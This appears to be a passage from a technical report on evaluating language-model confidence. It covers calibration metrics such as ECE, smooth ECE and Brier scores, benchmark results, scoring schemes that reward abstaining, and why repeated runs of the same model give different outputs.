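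Both figures depend on accuracy as well as ranking. If confidence has no relation to correctness, AURC equals the error rate, so a very accurate model gets a good AURC whatever its ranking. With Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Abbasli and colleagues found an AURC of 0.007 or less for every method. The grader must have marked nearly every answer right, because one of those methods had an AUROC of 0.161, far worse than guessing, and a ranking that poor could not otherwise have such a low AURC. Abbasli and colleagues instead took the low AURCs as a sign that ranking was easy on this dataset.

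### What is wrong with ECE

D's confidence is constant and equal to its overall accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this always gives an ECE of zero. All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence equals accuracy.

Real models can also get a low ECE by reporting nearly the same confidence on every item. In a small 2026 test, six OpenAI and Anthropic models estimated the sizes of various groups of birds. GPT-4o had the lowest ECE, but only because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied and happened to match. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the smallest errors in the estimates themselves. The test had only 54 items per model, which was too few to separate the strongest models but enough to show this effect.

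Scale, a company that provides training data and evaluations for AI, noticed a related effect with o3, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model. The model had a lower calibration error than other models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Most leading models got few of the questions right at the time, so giving lower confidence on average would reduce the error. Scale found no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins.

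Wide bins can hide calibration errors. E's ECE is 0.14 with ten equal-width bins but only 0.02 with a single bin, because its overconfidence on wrong answers and underconfidence on right ones cancel out.

Testers also differ in how they place the bins. Kim and Kang used ten bins of equal width, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used ten with equal numbers of answers. Lane reports that bins with equal numbers give less biased estimates, but they work badly when many answers have the same confidence. Suppose a tester splits D's ten answers, all with 80% confidence, into two bins of five. The order of the answers in the file then determines which bin each one falls into. If each bin gets one wrong answer, the ECE is 0. If both wrong answers land in the same bin, the accuracies are 60% and 100% and the ECE is 0.2.

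Round-number confidences are a problem for equal-width bins. With ten bins, a confidence of 0.9 falls exactly on the boundary between two of them, and the software's boundary rule determines whether it is grouped with the answers at 0.85 or those at 0.95.

In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) chose the number of bins based on the data, using the largest number for which accuracy still rose from each bin to the next.

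**Small samples.** Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE above zero. Chance makes a bin's accuracy a little too high or too low, and deviations in either direction increase ECE because it uses absolute values. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and has an 80% chance of getting each one right, its expected ECE is about 0.10 with 10 questions, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. With 10 questions, it has only a 30% chance of getting exactly eight right and matching D's ECE of 0.

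Using more bins makes this bias worse. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads 100 answers evenly over ten bins, each bin has ten answers and the expected ECE is again about 0.10. A tester who wants finer bins therefore needs more questions. Lane cites simulations in which two improved versions of ECE still needed at least 500 answers to reliably detect a calibration error of 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to detect one of 2 points. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, has only 198 questions.

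A tester can estimate the bias by simulation. The tester keeps the model's confidence figures, draws each outcome at random as if those figures were exactly right, computes the ECE, and repeats this a few hundred times. If the model's measured ECE is within the usual range of the simulated ones, the test has not detected any miscalibration.

**Rare events.** ECE measures the difference between confidence and accuracy, not their ratio. If a model gives 0.1% confidence to claims that are true 1% of the time, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but these claims add less than 0.01 to its ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense have a similar worry that standard calibration measures would not detect a problem when agents take very low-probability actions.

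A tiny change in confidence can cause a large change in ECE. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be adapted to language models. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right on half of them, so its ECE is 0. Its confidence then moves to 0.501 on the right answers and 0.499 on the wrong ones. If the tester treats each confidence value as its own group, one group is entirely right and the other entirely wrong, and the ECE rises to 0.499.

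### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid such jumps by replacing the bins with a weighted average. They spread each answer's error, *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, over nearby confidence levels *t*, using a bell-shaped weight *K* with width σ. Errors in opposite directions cancel where they overlap, and the score adds up what is left:

smooth ECE = ∫₀¹ |(1/*N*) × Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *K*(*p*ᵢ, *t*)| d*t*

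The result falls as σ increases, because more of the errors overlap. The method uses the σ at which the result equals σ, so the tester doesn't have to choose a setting. The method folds any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 back into that range.

In the example with 0.501 and 0.499, the two groups almost completely overlap, so the smooth ECE is only about 0.02. E's errors, at 0.9 and 0.3, hardly overlap, so its smooth ECE is 0.136, close to its ordinary ECE of 0.14. D still scores 0, because smoothing does not penalize constant forecasts.

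### The case for keeping ECE

The main argument for ECE is that it is easy to understand. An ECE of 0.14 means that confidence and accuracy differ by an average of 14 percentage points, and the reliability diagram shows where they differ. Błasiok and Nakkiran, who propose a replacement for ECE, suggest that this is partly why it has remained so popular.

ECE also isolates calibration, unlike the Brier score. A Brier score of 0.16 could come from D, which is perfectly calibrated, or from a more accurate model that is badly overconfident. A developer deciding whether to rescale a model's confidence therefore needs a separate calibration figure.

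The jumps may also be rarer in practice than in theory. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on image classifiers and got nearly identical results. They suggest that natural noise in data and training prevents the cases that cause jumps. This is weaker evidence for language models. For a finite set of inputs, they prove that a jump can happen only where a model gives at least two inputs the same confidence. Image classifiers rarely do this, but language models that state their confidence routinely do. Testers who score stated confidence would do well to compute both versions and compare the results.

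### Accuracy affects the calibration scores

The Brier score also has a limitation for comparing models, because it depends partly on their accuracy. Suppose one model is right 50% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.5, while another is right 90% of the time and always gives 0.9. Both are perfectly calibrated, and neither gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, because the score's uncertainty term, acc × (1 − acc), shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

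The Brier skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / (acc × (1 − acc))

Both of these models and D score 0, while E scores 0.84. A negative score means the constant forecast would have been better. With this correction, the skill score is no longer strictly proper, and it becomes unstable when accuracy is close to 100%, because the divisor is then close to zero.

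*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy distorts comparisons of ECE too. If two models give every answer a confidence of 0.95, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.05, even though they assign confidence identically. In 40 pairwise comparisons of models, differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67, so the more accurate model usually looked better calibrated.

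Whether this is a flaw depends on what the score is for. The model that is right 60% of the time misleads a person who reads "95%" much more, so it should have the higher ECE. But a researcher can't use these two numbers to tell whether larger models are better at recognising their own mistakes.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing models' calibration at equal accuracy. One method keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments. Another gives extra weight to the more accurate model's errors. To lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 60%, each right answer counts as 0.67 of an answer and each wrong one as 4. They tested Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models, comparing large models with small ones and reasoning modes with non-reasoning modes. Many apparent advantages in calibration shrank after the adjustment, and the ranking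 often reversed.

However, the adjusted scores mostly measure whether a model's confidence falls when it is wrong, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense. A model that always gives a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but after reweighting to 60% accuracy its ECE would be 0.30. The adjusted scores can explain why one model has a better ECE than another, but they shouldn't replace the ordinary ECE.

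### Which measures to report together

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy, ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, which is a good minimum. ECE measures how far the model's stated confidence is from its accuracy, AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from errors, and the Brier score measures the overall quality of the probabilities. Accuracy is needed alongside them because it affects both ECE and the Brier score. The signed gap is worth adding, since it takes one subtraction and shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. If the model will abstain or pass doubtful cases to a person, the tester should also report its accuracy at the planned abstention rate.

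Any one of these figures can mislead on its own. Abbasli and colleagues' method, which scores individual claims, had an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia questions, against 0.090 for a simple baseline that scored whole answers. But its Brier score was worse, at 0.208 against 0.163, and so was its AUROC, at 0.623 against 0.765. The comparison is not exact, because claims and whole answers are different units, but a reader who saw only the ECE would have picked the method that was worse at separating right from wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* reports several families of real models that resemble E, with confidence that separated right from wrong answers well but a high ECE.

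Publishing several measures also helps readers catch mistakes. If confidence matches accuracy in every bin, ECE is zero and the Brier score cannot be much above 0.25. Abbasli and colleagues report an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307 for one method with DeepSeek-R1, so at least one figure is probably wrong.

An ECE figure should be reported with the number and type of bins and the number of answers. Every measure needs a confidence interval, which the tester can get by bootstrapping. This means repeatedly drawing a new set of items at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the score each time. If the model has attempted each item more than once, the tester should draw each item with all its runs.

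## What tests of confidence and abstention have found

Most tests of confidence have the model rate its confidence in each answer as a number, then compare those numbers with the accuracy of the answers. A few let the model decline to answer and deduct points for wrong answers. In both designs, the results depend heavily on how hard the questions are and how the tester scores a refusal.

### ConfidenceBench

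For the test that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues describe in *Confidence Bench* (2026), the first author wrote 200 four-choice questions by hand. The team keeps them private so that no model can learn them in training. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone drops it into a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table
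- high-precision mathematics, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result (the answer is 85, but a model that rounds √867 to 29.445 gets 107)
- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel
- unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each question ends with a request for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt explains that 25 means a random guess. The team tested 15 models from 2025 and early 2026, counting GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort as three models. Every model answered all the questions three times at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives results for 10 of the 15 models and a human volunteer. Its last column is the Brier skill score, calculated from the published averages. This score compares a model with a constant forecast equal to its own accuracy.

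| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.13 |
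| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | −0.48 |

A guesser who is right a quarter of the time and always reports 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The last five models in the table scored worse, but the comparison is a little unfair because the Brier score is hardest on models that are right about half the time, and the guesser is right much less often. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by reporting its own accuracy on every answer. For Claude Opus 4.1, which was right 67% of the time, that baseline is 0.220, and the model did better, at 0.191. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly did worse than its baseline. Nearly all of its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they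 had little relation to whether it was right.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. They give first place to Claude Opus 4.6, but the two Brier scores differ only after the third decimal, and the Brier score measures more than calibration. By ECE, the best model was GPT-5 Standard, with a lead over Opus 4.6 too small to mean anything. A clearer case of the same point is the pair of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Low. Both were right on about 75% of the questions, and Opus 4.5 had nearly twice the calibration error.

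Larger Claude and Gemini models had better Brier scores than smaller models in the same family, though some of that advantage came from higher accuracy. GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low.

The best models reported about 25% confidence on the unknowable questions but were right considerably more often. The team considers this underconfidence harmless. It also suggests that some answer options give the answer away, which would mean those questions are not really unknowable.

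The human baseline is one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.002 worse than those of the two leading models, but the models' scores varied by 0.006 and 0.012 between runs, so the test does not show that models have overtaken people. The volunteer's reported overall accuracy of 70.5% is also inconsistent with the reported category scores, which were 88% in mathematics, 92% in spatial reasoning, 56% in word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions. With 50 questions in each category, these average 66%.

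Refusals are a bigger problem. The scoring rule treats a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hard questions. This gives each refusal an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. A calibrated model would therefore score better by refusing than by giving any answer with a confidence between 25% and 75%. At 50% confidence, for example, its expected score is 0.25. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, and in most of those the model was declining to reproduce copyrighted text, not expressing doubt. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time, and the Claude models almost never refused. The sample sizes published beside the scores exclude refusals, so it is also unclear whether the scores include them.

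### Hard questions and easy ones

Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on how difficult the benchmark is. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, after publishing their planned analyses (preregistration). On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and when judging whether supplied answers were hallucinated. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did very well, all but the smallest were underconfident.

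Those sets differ in much more than difficulty, so the team built a set called LifeEval in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and the age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The task ranges from easy, such as coming within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, to very hard, such as coming within 1 year when given only the person's sex.

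The correct confidence comes from US Social Security life tables. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r*, it is the chance of dying at an age from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*. To calculate it, the tester multiplies the chance of living to each age in that range by the chance of then dying at that age, and adds up the results. Every answer therefore has a known probability of being right, so the tester can check each confidence figure individually.

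With a margin of 1 year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes. A model that reported 60% for every question would be overconfident on the hard ones and underconfident on the easy ones.

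The averages hide a large difference between the five models marketed as reasoning models and the six chat models:

| LifeEval result | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence with difficulty | 0.168 | 0.732 |

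The last row is a regression slope. A slope of 1 means, roughly, that confidence stays the same however hard the question gets. Claude Haiku 3, which reported 80% confidence on average, had a slope of 0.996, and DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The best possible guesses would be right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages well. They differed mainly in how well their confidence reflected the uncertainty of their guesses. The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, so writing out some reasoning cannot fully explain the difference. As a group, the reasoning models showed no overall overconfidence on this test, and the hard-easy effect in LifeEval appeared mostly in the chat models.

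The study has some weaknesses. The models may have seen the life tables in training. The team dropped 54 answers in which a model hedged with words like "maybe", and these were presumably among the least confident. It also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. It changed LifeEval's scoring rule after preregistration and disclosed the change.

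Newer models' confidence can still be badly misleading on a particular task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* (October 2026) tested how six frontier models judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between the models, so a figure of 90% was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The result suggests testing a model's confidence on the task for which it will be used. It doesn't show that the same models' confidence is useless for arithmetic, since this was a single, unusual task.

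### Chatbots asked the same questions every day

People seldom ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, and they tend to take an answer without a caveat as certain. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested such everyday answers for its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. (Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five.) Some questions were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact checkers compared the replies by hand with reference answers they had written and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

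Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. The most common fault was misplaced certainty. Chatbots presented outdated policies and figures as current, or gave a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. In a few cases a chatbot clearly failed to answer the same question consistently, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A user who asks only once can't know that the chatbot will give a different answer the next day, or that the later answer will be the right one.

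Full Fact's benchmark doesn't produce a calibration score, because the chatbots give no confidence figures to compare with the outcomes. Its consistency criterion covers both repetition over time and changes of wording, which this report treats separately. Even when the wording is fixed, an answer can change from day to day by chance, because the company has updated the chatbot, or because the chatbot has found a different web page. Ten weeks of daily questions produce about 70 replies per question, but there are only 22 questions, so the findings are good evidence that these failures happen but only a weak guide to how often.

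The ODI, a British institute that studies the use of data, reached a similar view with CitizenQuery-UK, which tests 11 models on citizens' queries and records how often they abstain. The institute found high variance, with a long tail of poor answers, and considered this a threat to public trust.

### Scoring that gives credit for abstaining

An accuracy score treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A tester can change this by choosing a confidence threshold *t* and awarding 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

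*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when *q* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 90% chance of being right then scores 0.6 points on average, and one with a 60% chance scores −0.6.

The hypothetical models A and B from the first section show the effect. Each is right on about 80 of 100 items. A reports 95% confidence for everything, so it never abstains. B abstains on the 20 items where its confidence is only 20%, and gets 76 of the other 80 right.

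| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 80 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 72 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 40 |

Under ordinary grading, B loses 4 points by abstaining, so a developer looking only at that row would prefer A. At a threshold of 0.9, A would score higher if it abstained on every question.

The threshold should be based on how much errors harm the user. In the earlier example, checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an undetected error wastes an hour. Relying on an unchecked answer therefore saves 5 minutes if it is right and loses 55 if it is wrong. The loss is 11 times the gain, so *t* = 11/12, or about 92%, the same cut-off as before.

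This score measures how a model acts on its uncertainty, so it works even if the model never states a number. But a single threshold gives little detail. With *t* = 0.75, a model that can't distinguish a 76% chance of being correct from a 99% chance gets the same score as one that can, because both would answer. Getting more detail requires repeating the test at several thresholds. The tester also has to state the threshold in the prompt, because the model needs the penalty to decide when to abstain.

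### Does ordinary grading teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang make the best-known case for changing the scoring. They start with pretraining, in which a base model learns to predict text, and compare writing true statements with the simpler job of sorting true statements from false ones. They use the model to sort a mixture of half true statements and half random plausible errors, counting a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If this mislabels a fraction *m* of the mixture, at least about 2*m* of the text the model writes will be wrong. For example, a model that mislabels 20% will be wrong at least about 40% of the time.

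The result assumes that plausible errors far outnumber true statements. It also assumes that the model is calibrated in a limited sense, meaning that the statements to which it assigns high probability have about the same total probability under the model as in the training data. Standard pretraining pushes a model towards this kind of calibration, because a model without it could lower its training error just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

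Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names with dates. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Kalai and his co-authors do not think every AI system has to make such errors. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

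The second half of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove the habit. Ordinary grading is the case *t* = 0, where the expected score for answering is *q*, so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. The four researchers found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much if a model that abstains when unsure still scores worse on all the others. They want the established benchmarks to include a confidence threshold in their instructions and penalize errors accordingly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since made the case in Nature, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

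The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea isn't new. Penalties for guessing are indeed old, and the 2025 paper itself lists exams that use them or once did, including India's engineering entrance exam and the American SAT. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-choice question, which corresponds to *t* = 0.2 and gives blind guessing an expected score of zero. The newer part of the proposal is to put a much higher threshold into the benchmarks on which AI companies already compete.

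A more serious objection is that the proof identifies the strategy that maximizes a test score but doesn't establish that benchmark scores made today's models overconfident. Michael and colleagues raise the possibility that human raters prefer answers that sound sure, in which case training on their ratings would produce overconfidence even if every benchmark rewarded abstention. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which is consistent with either explanation.

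*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models can learn to refuse selectively when the training reward takes their confidence into account, and that a model with 4 billion parameters can match frontier models at this. The comparison used AUC, which measures discrimination, because the models differed widely in accuracy. The result makes the proposed remedy more plausible, but it doesn't establish what caused the problem.

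*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026) presents a method for training a model to adjust its behaviour to a threshold stated in the prompt, with no separate rule for turning confidence into a decision. For a time, it was doubtful whether a model could learn to do this. According to the paper, an earlier training method by Wu and colleagues failed to produce different behaviour at different thresholds.

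Penalizing wrong answers has drawbacks. At *t* = 0.75, a model that answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones scores −20, while a model that refuses every question scores 0. That ranking is correct for a user who must not act on a wrong answer, but it makes no sense for someone who wants ideas to check, which is a good reason to publish plain accuracy as well. Penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Marking a right answer wrong lowers the model's score by 1 point under ordinary grading and by 4 points at *t* = 0.75, because the model loses the point it earned and also receives the 3-point penalty.

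### AA-Omniscience and questions without an answer

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, already penalizes wrong answers. Its main index adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives nothing for abstaining, which is the rule above with *t* = 0.5. The scale runs from −100 to 100.

GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of the questions right, which the technology website Live in the Future reported as the highest accuracy any model had achieved on the test. The website also reported a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten. This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't get right. A model that answered every question and got 99% of them right would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%. GPT-5.5 didn't get 43% of the questions right,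 so it was wrong on about 37 or 38 questions in every 100 and abstained on only five or six.

These figures imply an index of about 20, well below the 57 for accuracy alone. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same answers would score about −55, although a model told about the higher penalty might have abstained more often.

Other benchmarks use questions for which abstaining is the only good response. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (2026) combines questions about invented things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts and information missing from the prompt. It measures calibration only on the questions a model tries to answer, so refusals can't distort the result as they can in ConfidenceBench. Reasoning may help less on such questions than it did in LifeEval. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of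 unanswerable questions, which found that training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining.

### Missing from developers' own reports

Nearly all of these results come from outside researchers. In a September 2026 review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration figures for nine models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and OLMo 3. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included the comparison of calibration before and after reinforcement learning, but later releases did not include such figures. The review does not cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether developers reported calibration in those models' system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks.

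Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and reviewers of scientific papers to treat a missing one as a flaw in the method. They consider this compatible with penalties for wrong answers, which change the main score, whereas a calibration score would be reported beside it. For multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and coding benchmarks, the developer already has the correctness marks and needs only a confidence figure for each answer. Running all of ConfidenceBench took 600 requests per model.

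## Why repeated runs differ and how many a score needs

A model can give different answers to the same input because the software picks tokens at random, the server rounds numbers differently from one request to the next, and the provider may alter the model. The tools and websites an agent uses can change too. Random picks and rounding scatter scores around an average, so more runs give a better estimate of that average, but a new version of the model can change the average.

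### Random choice of tokens

At any temperature above zero, a model can pick a token other than the most likely one, and the chance of this happening at least once grows with the length of the answer. If the most likely token has a 99% probability at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs will pick it every time. Most departures affect only the wording, but one in the middle of a calculation can change the result.

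A tester can try to repeat the same random choices by fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random sequence. This often isn't possible with commercial models. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic CHAOS* that OpenAI has offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

### Rounding and batches

At temperature zero, the model makes no random choices, yet its outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

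The underlying problem is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1230, 23.4 and 23.4. If it starts with 1230 + 23.4, it gets 1253.4, which it stores as 1250. Adding the other 23.4 gives 1273.4, which it stores as 1270. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and adding 1230 gives 1276.8, which it stores as 1280.

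Batching changes the order of addition as follows:

1. The server collects requests from several users into a batch and processes them together, which makes better use of the chip.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
3. The software divides the work among the chip's cores according to the batch size. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small one, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum between cores and combine the parts.
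4. The new grouping changes the rounding, which slightly changes the model's token probabilities.
5. If two tokens are nearly tied, their order can flip, and the software picks a different one even at temperature zero.
6. The rest of the answer builds on that token, so it can change as well.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded a flip of this kind. In one run, the most likely next token was "know" at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another, "have" was first at 46.65% and "know" second at 46.64%.

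Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order to how the chip schedules parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. Its engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. The server would also produce identical outputs if it received the same full set of requests. A single user sees variation because other users' requests differ each time.

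To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct outputs, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so different outputs can still receive the same grade. After the engineers changed the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

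Rounding can change grades too. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, which is less than three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Both figures are for a common 16-bit number format. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits.

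### Which tokens rounding affects most

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (January 2026) measured token probabilities directly in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters 50 times per setting on four types of chip, with other questions in the same batch. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied most, though the abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9. Those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The variation was similar in size across models and chips, and it grew with the batch size.

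The reason is softmax, the formula that turns a model's raw token scores into probabilities. Rounding changes all the raw scores by similar amounts, but the same change has less effect on a probability near 0 or 1. With two candidate tokens, raising one token's raw score by 0.1 moves its probability from 0.5 to 0.525, but from 0.99 only to 0.991. Rounding is more likely to change long answers than short ones because long answers contain more close choices, which may explain why reasoning models varied so much in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

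Fu and colleagues argue that rounding also matters at temperatures above zero, but they did not measure how it affects answers there. The effect is probably small compared with the effect of sampling. For example, if rounding shifts a token's probability from 50% to 52%, it changes about one pick in fifty.

### What identical outputs cost

In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software. The first version of the fix took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for a version built into SGLang, a program for serving models. The workloads differed, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. LMSYS recommends the setting mainly for debugging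 and reproducing results.

Thinking Machines Lab's fix gives identical results only within one chip design, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which presents a method that works across designs. Users of a commercial service can't install either method themselves.

Identical outputs help a developer find a bug, but they do not make a score more precise. Joshi and colleagues oppose determinism as a general goal because a single fixed answer does not show how often the model would have answered differently. The paper is polemical, but this point is sound for testing. If a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 run out of 100, a test that always reproduces the same run will probably miss it.

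### Changes by the provider and around an agent

Providers can replace a model with a new version under the same name. Joshi and colleagues point to `system_fingerprint`, a field OpenAI introduced to help users notice changes in its systems. A tester who finishes all the runs in one hour will not see such a change, while one who spreads them over a month may average two different models. When comparing two models, it is safer to alternate between them than to test one in May and the other in June. The tester should also record the dates and exact version names.

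Agent runs can also differ for reasons outside the model. A search may return a different page, a shop may have sold out of a product, or a tool may time out. An earlier run may also have left files or bookings behind. Resetting a simulated environment before each run removes most of this variation. Testers can't reset live websites, so they should save what the agent saw. Otherwise, a failure caused by a broken website looks the same as one caused by an unstable model.

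### ReasonBENCH

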